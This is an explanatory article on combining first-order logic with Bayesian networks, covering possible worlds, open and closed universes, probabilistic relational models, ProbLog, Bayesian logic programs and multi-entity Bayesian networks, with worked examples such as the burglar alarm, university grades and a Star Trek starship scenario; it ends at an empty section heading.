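# Combining First-Order Logic with Bayesian Networks

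## What can neither a Bayesian network nor first-order logic express alone?

A first-order probabilistic language is a formal language for writing probability models about objects and the relations between them. These languages describe the world in terms of objects and relations, as first-order logic does, and most of them handle uncertainty as Bayesian networks do, which are probability models in the form of graphs. Artificial intelligence researchers have proposed many such languages since the early 1990s, and the wider field is called statistical relational learning. In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, Stuart Russell argues for combining the two because "the world is uncertain and it has things in it". A Bayesian network can express uncertainty only about a list of variables specified in advance, while first-order logic can describe any number of things but cannot express degrees of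 belief.

### Bayesian networks

A random variable is a quantity that takes one of several possible values, each with some probability. In the simplest case, the values are true and false. The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B), if P(B) is not zero.

A Bayesian network has one node for each random variable and arrows between some of the nodes. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting node. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each node also has a local distribution, which gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

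The usual example comes from Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s. A burglary or an earthquake can set off the burglar alarm in Pearl's house, so arrows run from Burglary and Earthquake to Alarm. In Russell's version, a burglary has probability 0.003 and an earthquake 0.002. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if both happen, 0.8 if only a burglary happens, 0.4 if only an earthquake happens, and 0.01 if neither happens.

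To get the probability of a complete assignment of values, one multiplies the local probabilities together:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

For the alarm this becomes P(Burglary) × P(Earthquake) × P(Alarm | Burglary, Earthquake). Three true-or-false variables have eight combinations of values, with these probabilities:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Alarm | Probability |
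|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.0000054 |
| true | true | false | 0.0000006 |
| true | false | true | 0.0023952 |
| true | false | false | 0.0005988 |
| false | true | true | 0.0007976 |
| false | true | false | 0.0011964 |
| false | false | true | 0.00995006 |
| false | false | false | 0.98505594 |

We can now answer any question about the three variables by adding up rows. The four rows with a ringing alarm sum to about 0.0131. Two of those rows contain a burglary, and they sum to about 0.0024, so the probability of a burglary given a ringing alarm is about 18%. If Pearl then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, the probability of a burglary drops to about 0.7%, because the earthquake already explains the alarm.

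The network needs six numbers where a full table needs seven (the eighth follows from the rest), which is only a small saving. With 20 true-or-false variables, the full table needs more than a million numbers, while a network in which no node has more than two parents needs at most 80. The saving comes from the missing arrows, each of which represents an assumption of independence. Once the values of a node's parents are fixed, the only other variables that can change its probability are those further down the arrows.

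Every well-formed network defines exactly one probability distribution, whereas an arbitrary set of probability statements may contradict itself or fit many different distributions.

The variables in a Bayesian network have no internal structure. "Burglary" is a single name that the graph doesn't mark as a fact about a house, so nothing connects it with the same kind of fact about the house next door.

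### First-order logic

Propositional logic has the same limitation. It joins simple statements such as "it is raining" with "and", "or", "not" and "if". *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a paper on automatically translating reasoning problems into logic, notes in its appendix that propositional logic treats each simple statement as an indivisible unit, so it cannot represent relations between objects.

First-order logic, which Gottlob Frege and Charles Sanders Peirce invented independently in the late nineteenth century, represents the parts of a statement. Constants, such as William, name objects. Predicates express properties and relations, as in Burglary(h) or Loves(x, y). Functions map one object to another, as in Father(William). Variables, such as x and h, stand for unspecified objects. Quantifiers make general claims about them, with ∀x meaning "for every x" and ∃y meaning "there is a y".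 The order of the quantifiers matters, since ∀x ∃y Loves(x, y) means that everyone loves someone, while ∃y ∀x Loves(x, y) means that there is someone whom everyone loves.

The gain in brevity can be enormous. Russell, in *Unifying logic and probability*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the article, compares the length of the rules of chess in three kinds of language, assuming 32 pieces, 64 squares and about 100 moves:

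- about 10³⁸ pages as a table of transitions from each board position to the next
- about 100,000 pages in propositional logic
- about one page in first-order logic

Propositional logic needs a separate symbol for every combination of piece, square and move, such as the white king standing on c4 at move 12. On these figures, that makes 204,800 symbols before counting any rules. First-order logic covers them all with the single predicate On(color, piece, x, y, t). The page counts are rough, but the gaps between them are so wide that the imprecision matters little. Russell puts Bayesian networks on the same level as propositional logic in this comparison. A shorter model also takes less data to learn because it has fewer parts.

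Logicians use possible worlds to define what a first-order sentence means. A possible world fully specifies which objects exist, what properties they have, how they are related and which object each constant refers to. In each world, every sentence is either true or false. The eight rows of the alarm table are also possible worlds, for a very small propositional language.

A first-order theory consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them. A sentence follows if it is true in every possible world where the axioms are true. As Kathryn Laskey (2006) explains in *First-Order Bayesian Logic*, a theory therefore gives a definite truth value only to sentences that have the same value in all of those worlds. For any other sentence, we can conclude only that its truth value is indeterminate.

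Suppose the axioms are that every burglary sets off the alarm in the house concerned, that every earthquake does so as well, and that the alarm in House 1 is ringing. These axioms don't determine whether there was a burglary in House 1. In some of the worlds that fit them there was, in others there was an earthquake, and in others the alarm went off for no reason. Nor do the axioms give the burglary a probability, such as 18%. A better theorem prover would not help, because the axioms lack the necessary information. Kurt Gödel proved that first-order logic is complete, meaning that whatever is true in all the worlds of a theory has a proof.

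Adding axioms is a poor solution because most useful generalizations about alarms have exceptions. With Russell's probabilities, the alarm fails to go off in a fifth of burglaries that happen without an earthquake, so even the axiom that every burglary sets off the alarm is false.

### The alarm in many houses

Russell extends the alarm example to several geological fault regions, each with its own houses. An earthquake can set off every alarm in its region, while each burglary affects one house. With two houses in region A and three in region B, the Bayesian network has two earthquake nodes, five burglary nodes and five alarm nodes. All five alarm nodes have the same local distribution, but a modeller using only a Bayesian network must enter it five times. Adding a sixth house means adding two more nodes by hand.

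Using a separate three-node network for each house would take less work, but it would give wrong answers because houses in the same region share earthquakes. With the numbers above, one ringing alarm raises the probability of an earthquake in the region from 0.2% to about 6%. A second raises it to about 68%, and a third to about 99%. With separate networks, the probability would stay at about 6% however many alarms were ringing.

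Laskey describes the same difficulty in a network for diagnosing a machine, with variables for the state of its belt, the room temperature and the owner's maintenance practice. Machines in the same room share a temperature, and machines with the same owner share a maintenance practice, but a network for a single machine cannot represent either fact. A machine may also have several belts, so the number of parents of the engine's node varies, but an ordinary probability table requires a fixed number.

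The remedy for repeated structure is to borrow variables from logic. In the notation Russell uses, slightly simplified, the whole alarm model for any list of houses and regions is:

```
Burglary(h)   ~ Bernoulli(0.003)
Earthquake(r) ~ Bernoulli(0.002)
Alarm(h)      ~ Table(Burglary(h), Earthquake(FaultRegion(h)))
```

The sign ~ means "has the distribution", and Bernoulli(0.003) means true with probability 0.003. The variable h stands for a house and r for a region, and the function FaultRegion maps a house to its region. Each line is a template, a dependency or formula that the modeller writes once with variables and reuses for every object that fits. Grounding a template means replacing its variables with particular objects. Grounding all three templates for the five houses and two regions gives the twelve-node network described above. This ground network is an ordinary Bayesian network,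 so any algorithm for Bayesian networks will run on it.

Templates save the modeller from copying, but grounding still requires a list of the houses. *Of Starships and Klingons*, a 2005 paper (Laskey and da Costa, 2012), illustrates this with a starship whose crew cannot know in advance how many other ships they will meet. They could prepare a Bayesian network for each possible number of ships, but they would not know which one to use while the number is uncertain.

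The number of houses can change the probability of an earthquake a good deal. If a region has only two houses and both alarms are ringing, the probability is about 68%, as before. If it has three more houses and their alarms are silent, the probability is about 32%. Someone who hears two alarms and does not know how many others are silent has no single network to compute the probability from.

The workarounds for this are awkward. One is to give each candidate number of houses a probability and average over the corresponding networks. This works for a short range of numbers, but the averaging takes place outside any one network and has no natural end if the number of houses has no upper limit. Another is to list more houses than there could be and add a variable Exists(h) for each. Milch and Russell (2007), in their survey of the field, *First-Order Probabilistic Languages*, accept that this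 works to some extent. But the modeller must still name every object that could exist, and write the local distributions so that a house for which Exists is false has no influence on anything else.

### Closed and open universes

The list of houses relies on two assumptions. The unique-names assumption is that different names refer to different objects. The domain-closure assumption is that every object has a name. A language with both has a closed universe, in which all objects are known and each has exactly one name. Databases and logic programs usually work this way.

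Full first-order logic makes neither assumption. Russell illustrates the difference with two facts, that Bill is the father of William and that Bill is the father of Junior. In a closed universe Bill has exactly two children, but in an open universe he could have any number from one upwards, since William and Junior may be the same person and there may be other, unmentioned children.

An open universe also allows more possible worlds than a closed one. For a language with two constants, A and B, and one relation between pairs of objects, a closed universe contains two objects and so four ordered pairs. The relation holds or fails for each pair, which makes 2⁴ = 16 worlds. An open universe for the same language has infinitely many worlds, because a world can contain any positive number of objects. In some of these worlds, A and B refer to the same object.

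Assigning probabilities to possible worlds is harder when the worlds can contain different objects. A closed-universe model needs probabilities only for the properties and relations of a fixed list of objects. An open-universe model allows the objects to vary, so it also needs a rule for how many there are, which some languages provide as a number statement.

Combining the two is worth the extra work when data lack reliable labels. A radar blip doesn't identify the aircraft, and two differently spelled entries in two bibliographies may or may not refer to the same paper. Existence uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a supposed object is real, and identity uncertainty is uncertainty about whether two names or observations refer to the same object.

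### Three meanings of "open"

Writers in this area use "open" in three senses, and a model can be open in one sense and closed in another. One sense concerns unknown objects, such as Bill's unmentioned children.

Another concerns unrecorded facts about known objects. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not go there. Reiter named this the closed-world assumption, under which any statement one cannot prove from the database counts as false.

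A second example of Reiter's shows how the closed-world assumption can change the answer to a query. A database lists four teachers, a, b, c and d, and records that a and b teach student B. If we ask who does not teach B, the answer under the closed-world assumption is c and d. There is no provable answer under the open-world assumption, because a missing record does not prove that a teacher doesn't teach B. The list of teachers is the same in both cases, so the difference is not due to unknown objects.

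Probabilistic databases attach a probability to each recorded fact and traditionally give unrecorded facts a probability of zero. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) illustrates the alternative with a table of four pairs, (A, 1), (B, 1), (B, 2) and (C, 3), with probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If unlisted pairs have probability zero, A can never be paired with two numbers, and another object, D, can never appear. The paper instead gives each unlisted pair (x, i) the probability 2⁻ⁱ. These probabilities have a finite sum, which is enough to define a proper distribution, and every finite combination of distinct facts now has a positive probability, including combinations with facts about D or numbers above 3.

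Simply dropping the closed-world assumption can leave a database too imprecise to give reasonable answers. Friedman and Van den Broeck (2019) make this argument about earlier open-world versions in *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, and they add constraints on what the missing facts may be.

A ground Bayesian network is open-world about facts but closed-world about objects. If nobody has reported whether there was a burglary in House 4, the network gives the burglary a probability rather than treating it as false. However, a house that is not on the list has no node.

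The remaining sense concerns new axioms. Laskey and da Costa call their formalism, multi-entity Bayesian networks, "inherently open" because a user can enter an observation as a new axiom, and the probabilities of everything else change accordingly. A user can also add axioms in classical logic, but they can only settle undecided sentences or produce a contradiction, not make a sentence somewhat more likely. The openness of multi-entity Bayesian networks is also limited, because an observation concerns a random variable already in the theory and so adds no new vocabulary.

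### From model-construction programs to languages

Logicians attached probabilities directly to sentences long before Bayesian networks existed, but the languages that extend Bayesian networks have a more practical origin. Soon after Bayesian networks came into use, researchers building applications ran into repeated structure. At first they wrote ordinary programs with loops that added an earthquake node for each region, and a burglary node and an alarm node for each house in that region. A program like this fixes the structure in advance, so every possible world has the same variables with the same connections. Russell remarks that no one regarded the program itself as something a learning algorithm might produce.

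In the early 1990s, several researchers moved the general knowledge out of the program and into a set of rules. *CP-logic* (2009) describes this approach, knowledge-based model construction, as using a single description for a whole class of models and a procedure that builds a suitable model for each query. John Breese published such a system in 1992, with rules that resemble those of a logic program. *Using First-Order Probability Logic for the Construction of Bayesian Networks* (Bacchus, 2013), a 1993 conference paper that went online twenty years later, starts from a knowledge base in a first-order logic with probabilities. Its procedure selects the statistics that best fit the event in question and assembles them into a Bayesian network. Bacchus concedes fundamental difficulties with fully general knowledge, but reports that the method is practical for quite rich knowledge bases and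 builds a far wider range of networks than the templates of the time allowed.

Other work of those years included David Poole's logic programs with independent random choices (1993) and BUGS (1994), a statistics package in which a rectangle around part of a graph, known as a plate, means "repeat this part". The main languages followed over the next decade:

- 1997: Ngo and Haddawy's probabilistic knowledge bases, which construct a network for each query; Sato's PRISM, a logic programming language with random choices; and Koller and Pfeffer's object-oriented Bayesian networks, in which classes of objects carry their own probabilities.
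- 1998: Probabilistic relational models, also from Koller and Pfeffer, which combine Bayesian networks with the structure of a relational database.
- 2001: Kersting and De Raedt's Bayesian logic programs, in which logical rules describe fragments of a Bayesian network.
- 2004: DAPER, from Heckerman, Meek and Koller, a diagram language that can represent both plates and probabilistic relational models.
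- 2005: Multi-entity Bayesian networks in Laskey's full first-order version, which assembles networks from reusable fragments; and Bayesian logic, which Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *BLOG*, designed for worlds with unknown objects and identity uncertainty.
- 2006: Richardson and Domingos's Markov logic, which attaches weights to first-order formulas and grounds them into an undirected graph.

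Most of these languages assume a closed universe. Milch and Russell name only three prominent ones that make unknown objects a basic part of their semantics: probabilistic relational models, multi-entity Bayesian networks and Bayesian logic. They add that multi-entity Bayesian networks require the modeller to list every object that might exist, and that probabilistic relational models have no single notation for the various kinds of unknown object they allow.

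## How does a probabilistic relational model turn a database into a Bayesian network?

A probabilistic relational model (PRM) is a set of templates for a Bayesian network, written in the vocabulary of a relational database. The alarm templates above needed a list of houses and a function from houses to regions. In a PRM, the database tables supply both. A different database gives a different ground network with the same local distributions. *Probabilistic frame-based systems* (Koller and Pfeffer, 1998) developed the idea for frame systems, an older way of storing knowledge in which each kind of thing has a form with slots to fill in. Later versions use database tables instead.

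### Classes, attributes and links

The usual example is a university. *Probabilistic Relational Models*, by Getoor, Friedman and colleagues, describes a version with four classes of objects: Professor, Student, Course and Registration. Each class corresponds to a table, and each object to a row in it. An attribute is a column that holds a property, such as Student.Intelligence or Course.Difficulty.

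Other columns link a row to rows in other tables. Each row in the Registration table refers to one student and one course, and each row in the Course table refers to the professor who teaches it. Database designers call such a column a foreign key, while Getoor and colleagues call it a reference slot.

The model treats a registration as an object with its own row because a grade belongs to a student and a course together. Koller points out in *Probabilistic Models of Relational Domains* that any relation can become a class in this way, even one with three or more participants.

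Links also work in reverse. Reversing the link from registrations to students gives all of a student's registrations. A "slot chain" follows several links in sequence, forwards or backwards. For example, Student.Registered-In.Course.Instructor leads from a student to their registrations, then to the courses and their instructors. A chain of only forward links always ends at one object, but a chain with a reversed link can end at any number.

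The modeller then lists the parents of each attribute. A parent can be another attribute of the same object, as when a professor's popularity depends on teaching ability. It can also be an attribute at the end of a chain of links between objects. The parents of Registration.Grade are Registration.Student.Intelligence and Registration.Course.Difficulty. A student's satisfaction with a course depends on Registration.Course.Instructor.Teaching-Ability, which follows one link from the registration to the course and a second from the course to its instructor.

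Each attribute also needs a local distribution, which all objects of the class share. The model therefore needs no more parameters for a university with ten thousand students than for one with three.

### The relational skeleton

A relational skeleton is the list of objects and links to which one applies the model. To get one from a database, keep the rows and the links but erase the attributes. Getoor, Friedman and colleagues, in *Learning Probabilistic Relational Models*, a set of lecture slides, show this by replacing every attribute value with question marks. For three students and two courses, the Registration table might look like this:

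| Registration | Student | Course | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Ann | Logic | ? |
| R2 | Ben | Logic | ? |
| R3 | Carla | Geology | ? |

The Student table has a question mark for each student's ability, and the Course table has one for each course's difficulty. That makes eight question marks in all, and each is a random variable in the ground network. Arrows run to each grade from the ability of the student and the difficulty of the course in the same row. Any values already in the database serve as evidence.

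A possible world is one way of filling in all the question marks. Its probability is a product over every object x and every attribute A of that object:

P(world | skeleton) = ∏ₓ ∏_A P(x.A | parents of x.A)

This is the product formula for Bayesian networks, except that objects of the same class share a local distribution and the links in the skeleton determine each variable's parents.

### A worked example

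Suppose that each student is able with probability 0.6 and each course is hard with probability 0.4. The chance of a top grade depends on both:

| Student | Course | Chance of a top grade |
|---|---|---|
| able | easy | 0.9 |
| able | hard | 0.6 |
| not able | easy | 0.5 |
| not able | hard | 0.2 |

These six numbers complete the model. Each of the eight variables has two values, so there are 256 possible worlds. In one of them, Ann is not able but the other two students are, Logic is hard, Geology is easy, and everyone but Ann gets a top grade. The probability of this world is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 for the students, times 0.4 × 0.6 for the courses, times 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 for the grades, or about 0.015.

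Before any grades come in, each student has a 0.74 chance of a top grade if the course is easy and a 0.44 chance if it is hard. Weighted by how likely the course is to be easy or hard, the overall chance is 0.62.

Now suppose Ann gets a lower grade in Logic. A lower grade has probability 0.26 in an easy course and 0.56 in a hard one, so by Bayes' rule

P(Logic is hard | Ann's grade) = (0.4 × 0.56) / (0.4 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.26) ≈ 0.59

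The probability that Logic is hard has gone up from 0.40 to 0.59. Ben takes the same course, so his chance of a top grade falls from 0.62 to about 0.56. Carla's chance stays at 0.62, because nothing connects her grade with Ann's.

Ann's grade also lowers the probability that she is able, from 0.60 to about 0.35. If Ben then gets a lower grade too, that probability rises slightly, to 0.38, because a hard course now explains more of Ann's result.

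Evidence about one course can also change predictions for another. Suppose Ann takes Geology as well, which adds one row to the skeleton and one node to the network. After the lower grade in Logic, her chance of a top grade in Geology is about 0.52. If she gets one, the probability that Logic is hard rises again, from 0.59 to 0.63, and Ben's chance falls to 0.55. Carla's chance rises to about 0.66, because Geology now looks easier. These effects all follow from one template for grades and the links in the table, without the modeller writing any rule about how one student's grades bear on another's.

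### Avoiding cycles

The product formula is sure to define a proper distribution if no variable in the ground network depends on itself, directly or through other variables. For a single skeleton, one can check this by building the network and looking for cycles. The same model might still produce a cycle with another database, so Getoor and colleagues also give a test for the model itself.

The test uses a graph with one node for each attribute of each class. If attribute B is a parent of attribute A, an arrow runs from B to A, however long the chain of links between them. If this graph has no cycles, no skeleton can produce a cycle in the ground network.

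The university model's graph has no cycle. But suppose the modeller assumes that good ratings motivate professors, and so makes teaching ability depend on course ratings. Ratings already depend on students' satisfaction, which depends on teaching ability, so the graph now has a cycle. The ground network also has one if any professor teaches a course with a registered student.

Some valid models fail the test. In a model of blood types, each person's genes depend on the genes of their mother and father. At class level, the genes of a Person depend on the genes of a Person, which is a cycle. But no real family tree produces a cycle, because nobody is their own ancestor. Getoor and colleagues therefore let the modeller declare that certain links, such as Mother and Father, never lead back to their starting point. A cycle in the class-level graph is then acceptable if it uses at least one of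 these links and all its other steps stay within a single object.

This doesn't help with mutual influences. Web pages that link to each other tend to have related topics, and neither topic comes first. Koller says that one could impose an arbitrary direction, but not with class-level templates. She uses undirected graphs for such cases, as Markov logic does.

### When the number of parents varies

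A grade always has two parents, so a table with four rows can specify its distribution. But a student's class ranking depends on all the student's grades, and one student may have taken two courses and another twelve. No single table fits both, so the model needs a combining rule, which turns any number of parents into one local distribution.

PRMs mostly use aggregation, which summarizes the parents' values in a single value, such as their mean, mode (the most common value), maximum or count. An ordinary table then gives the child's probabilities for each value of the summary. In one of Koller's examples, a student receives honours with probability 0.8 if the average grade is A, 0.4 if it is B and 0.1 if it is C. In the ground network, the average becomes an extra node between the grades and the honours.

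Koller and Pfeffer's original version used yes-or-no summaries instead. For example, an assistant professor's chance of tenure might depend on whether at least ten of their papers have had a high impact. The network for a professor named Gump includes nodes for 50 possible papers, because the number of papers is uncertain but can't exceed 50.

Noisy-or works differently. It suits an effect with several possible causes, each of which can produce the effect without the others. If cause i is present, it produces the effect with probability pᵢ, independently of the other causes. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails:

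P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

where the product covers only the causes that are present. The alarm in Russell's table nearly follows this rule. A burglary alone sets it off with probability 0.8 and an earthquake alone with probability 0.4, which noisy-or combines to 0.88, while the table has 0.9.

Heckerman, Meek and Koller (2004), in *Probabilistic Models for Relational Data*, give a medical example in which a physician has listed the possible causes of each symptom. One symptom has a single disease as its parent and two others have two each. The following table compares the rules for such a symptom, assuming that each disease present causes it with probability 0.2:

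| Possible causes | Causes present | Mean | Mode | Count | Noisy-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | present | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | present | 3 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | absent | 1 | 0.20 |

The mean and the mode are the same whether one cause out of one is active or three out of three. They also change when absent diseases are added to the list, which should make no difference to the patient. The count and noisy-or avoid both problems. Noisy-or needs only one number per cause, while a count needs a probability for every possible total. For grades, though, the mean is the better choice, since a student with twelve mediocre grades shouldn't outrank one with four excellent ones.

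The choice of rule is therefore an assumption about the subject, and the database schema doesn't determine it. Aggregation also loses information. A student with an A and a C has the same average as one with two Bs, so a model that uses only the average must give both students the same chance of honours.

### Uncertain links

A basic PRM takes every link as given. It can predict Ann's grade in Logic, but not whether she will take Logic or how many courses she will take. Similarly, Getoor, Friedman and colleagues point out in *Learning Probabilistic Models of Relational Structure* that such a model cannot predict that a bank is laundering money for a drug cartel, because that relationship is a link. A basic PRM also cannot learn anything from the presence of links, although the citations in a paper are good evidence of its topic. Their two extensions address these problems.

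In reference uncertainty, the link exists but its target is unknown. Suppose a cinema is showing a film and we don't know which one. Giving each film its own probability would take a great many numbers, and they would be useless for next year's films. So the model first chooses a group of films, and then picks a film from that group with equal chances for each:

P(the link points to y) = P(group of y | parents) / (number of objects in that group)

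In Getoor and colleagues' example, the groups are genres, and the choice of genre depends on the type of cinema. A multiplex shows a thriller with probability 0.9 and a foreign film with probability 0.1. An art cinema shows a foreign film with probability 0.7 and a thriller with probability 0.3. With three thrillers and two foreign films available, each thriller has a probability of 0.30 of being shown at the multiplex and 0.10 at the art cinema. The same model applies unchanged to another list of films. But two films of the same genre have equal chances unless the modeller divides the films into smaller groups.

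In existence uncertainty, the number of links is unknown as well. For a collection of papers in which any paper might cite any other, the model includes a potential citation for every ordered pair of papers, with a true-or-false attribute Exists. This attribute can have parents like any other. In the example, a theory paper cites another given theory paper with probability 0.005, and the probability for two papers on different topics is at most 0.003. Observing that a paper cites several theory papers therefore raises the probability that it is a theory paper.

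The probabilities are small because a thousand papers have about a million potential citations, nearly all of them absent. Getoor and colleagues call the full list of potential citations a purely conceptual device, which one never has to build. The absent citations still affect the probabilities, since a missing citation is also weak evidence about the papers' topics.

Heckerman and colleagues show that the first extension reduces to the second. They represent a garbled citation with an Exists variable for each paper it might refer to, and add a constraint that exactly one of these variables is true. A similar constraint can limit each paper to ten recorded citations.

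Uncertain links complicate the test for cycles. If we don't know which film a cinema is showing, its profits might depend on the popularity of any film, so the graph needs an arrow to the profits from every film's popularity. If the choice of film depends on genre, the graph also needs an arrow to that choice from every film's genre.

Both extensions assume that the papers, films and cinemas themselves are known. Only the links between them are in doubt.

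### Plates, object-oriented networks and DAPER

Several related languages differ mainly in which links they can express. Plates, the rectangles that mark repeated parts of a graph, can sit inside one another. For instance, a plate for patients inside a plate for hospitals means that each hospital has its own patients. Statisticians mostly use plates, and computer scientists mostly use PRMs. Heckerman and colleagues knew of no formal definition of plates and supplied one. In traditional plate diagrams, an arrow cannot leave the plate where it starts, and it connects only variables of the same object. An ordinary plate diagram therefore cannot directly show that a person's genes depend on those of two other people.

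An earlier paper, Koller and Pfeffer's *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks*, builds large objects out of smaller ones and lets a subclass inherit parts of its model from a more general class. Koller later described object-oriented Bayesian networks as PRMs with only one type of link, "part of". That link can relate an engine to its components, but not a student to a course. The restriction speeds up inference because each object interacts with the rest of the network only through a limited set of variables.

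DAPER (the directed acyclic probabilistic entity-relationship model) is more expressive than traditional plates or the original PRMs. It starts from an entity-relationship diagram, which designers often draw before they build a database, and adds arrows between attributes. Each arrow can have a condition written in first-order logic. When the model is applied to a skeleton, an arrow is drawn between two particular objects only if they satisfy the condition.

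Heckerman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grade that depends on whether the student's advisor is a friend of the course's teacher. An arrow runs to the grade from the variable that records whether professor q is a friend of professor p, on the condition that p teaches the course and q advises the student. Two paths lead from the friendship to the grade, one through the course and one through the student. A chain of links follows a single path, so a traditional PRM cannot express this dependency. The paper then redefines plates and PRMs to allow the same conditions, which makes all three languages equivalent.

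### Probabilistic logic programs

PRMs attach a probability to each dependency. Probabilistic logic programs keep the dependencies certain and put all the randomness into independent facts. David Poole and Taisuke Sato developed this approach in the 1990s, and ProbLog, which appeared in 2007, is one of the simplest languages of this kind. De Raedt and Kimmig (2013), in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, explain it with another version of the alarm, which looks like this without its last rule:

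```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.7::hears_alarm(mary).
0.4::hears_alarm(john).

alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

The sign :- means "if", and a comma in a rule means "and". The first line makes burglary true with probability 0.1. The last line means that anyone who hears the alarm calls.

To generate a possible world, one decides at random whether each of the four facts is true, then applies the rules until nothing new follows. Anything that does not follow is false in that world, as under Reiter's closed-world assumption. Suppose there is a burglary but no earthquake, and Mary would hear an alarm but John would not. This combination has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.0336, and the rules imply that the alarm rings and Mary calls.

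Mary calls in six of the 16 combinations of the four facts, and the probabilities of those six add up to 0.196. A direct calculation gives the same result. The alarm rings unless both causes are absent, so its probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Mary hears it with probability 0.7, so she calls with probability 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196.

The consequences of independent facts can depend on each other. With no evidence, the probability that John calls is 0.112. If Mary has called, the alarm must have rung, so the probability that John calls rises to 0.4 and the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to about 0.36.

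Two rules with the same conclusion behave like a noisy-or. De Raedt and Kimmig use an example from the literature in which someone plays Russian roulette with two guns, each of which kills with probability 1/6. Pulling both triggers is fatal with probability 1 − (5/6)², or about 0.31. The modeller doesn't have to specify a combining rule, because it follows from the meaning of the program. To make a rule unreliable, the modeller can add a random fact as a condition, just as hearing the alarm is a condition for calling.

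Rules may also contain "not". In another version of the program, people who have gossip to share call even when there is no alarm. If Mary has gossip with probability 0.3, the new rule adds 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.216, and the probability that she calls rises to 0.412.

Probabilistic logic programs are first-order because their statements can contain variables. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013) describes statements such as `0.7::hears_alarm(X) :- person(X)`, which defines a separate random fact for each person on a list. The list has the same role as the relational skeleton of a PRM.

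Sato's theory, which he called the distribution semantics, is more general than this example. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (2008) explains that it starts from a possibly infinite collection of basic facts with a probability distribution over them, and adds rules whose conclusions never include those facts. Without that restriction, a rule could make a basic fact true after chance had made it false. The languages in this family differ mainly in their basic random choices. According to *The Magic of Logical Inference in Probabilistic Programming* (2011), ProbLog uses true-or-false facts, while Sato's PRISM and Poole's Independent Choice Logic use switches with several possible values. CP-logic puts the choice in the conclusion of a rule, so a rule about drawing a ball from an urn can have red, green and blue as its possible outcomes. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic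 Logic Programs* (2025) still defines a ProbLog program as a finite set of deterministic rules plus a finite set of independent probabilistic facts.

### Bayesian logic programs

Bayesian logic programs also use the notation of logic programming, but to build a Bayesian network. Each rule lists the parents of a variable, and the modeller supplies a local distribution, whereas a ProbLog rule determines its conclusion once its conditions are true. If several rules lead to the same variable, a combining rule merges their distributions.

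An expression such as height(ann) is therefore a random variable, whose value can be a number, rather than a statement that is true or false. In *Bayesian Logic Programs*, Kersting and De Raedt use the inheritance of height as their example. People whose parents are not in the model have a mean height of 175 cm, with a variance of 60. Everyone else's height has the same variance around the average of their parents' heights.

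In the example family, John is descended from Ann along three lines, each three generations long. Each generation halves the effect of Ann's height, so each line passes on an eighth of her difference from the mean. If we learn that Ann is 165 cm tall, 10 cm below the mean, John's expected height falls by 3.75 cm, to 171.25 cm. Because the rules use variables, the same program works for another family if we change the list of parents and children.

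A variable gets a node if its statement follows from the program's rules, read as ordinary logic. Its parents are the conditions of the rule that produced it. Rules that refer to the next moment in time, or to the successor of a number, can generate infinitely many nodes. A query may still need only a small part of this network, because variables that are not ancestors of the query or the evidence cannot affect the answer.

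## How does a multi-entity Bayesian network build a model for the situation at hand?

A multi-entity Bayesian network (MEBN) stores general knowledge as small fragments of a Bayesian network, with variables that stand for objects. To answer a query, a program copies the relevant fragments, substitutes specific objects for the variables and joins the copies into an ordinary Bayesian network. Unlike a basic PRM, a MEBN can also represent uncertainty about how many objects there are, their types and how they are related.

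The usual example, from the starship paper by Laskey and da Costa, is based on *Star Trek*. The crew of the Enterprise want to know how much danger nearby ships pose. Some enemy ships can cloak themselves, which hides them from ordinary sensors and leaves only a slight magnetic disturbance. *Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks Without Multi-Tears*, a longer introduction by da Costa and Laskey, gives probabilities for the magnetic sensor. In deep space, it reads "high" 7% of the time if a cloaked ship is nearby and 5% of the time if not, so a single high reading multiplies the odds of a cloaked ship by only 1.4.

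### MFrags

An MFrag, short for MEBN fragment, has five parts. The one for the danger to the Enterprise illustrates them:

- Context variables are conditions that must be true for the fragment to apply. One condition here is that s is the crew's own ship, and another is that st is a starship.
- Input variables influence other variables in the fragment but get their own probabilities elsewhere. Here they are HarmPotential(st, t), which is true if ship st can harm the Enterprise at time t, and OpSpec(st), the species that operates the ship.
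- Resident variables are the ones whose probabilities the fragment defines. The only one here is DangerToSelf(s, t), which can be unacceptable, high, medium or low.
- The fragment graph contains the input and resident variables, with arrows for direct influences. It has no cycles, and no arrow leads into an input variable.
- Each resident variable has a local distribution.

To apply the fragment, one replaces its variables with unique identifiers. Each identifier begins with an exclamation mark, and different objects always have different identifiers. For example, !ST0 is the Enterprise, !ST1 is another ship, !Z1 is a zone of space and !T1 is a moment in time.

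Some substitutions make no sense, so the language has a third truth value, Absurd. IsOwnStarship(!ST0) is true and IsOwnStarship(!ST1) is false, but IsOwnStarship(!Z1) is Absurd because a zone of space is not a ship. The basic language has no built-in types, so it uses Absurd to check types. A senseless substitution fails the context conditions and has no influence.

In *MEBN*, her full technical report on the language, Laskey (2006) points out that PRMs, plates and object-oriented networks lack context conditions. An aggregation function that ignores the irrelevant parents can achieve a similar effect in those languages, but she finds this more cumbersome.

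### How any number of ships can affect the danger

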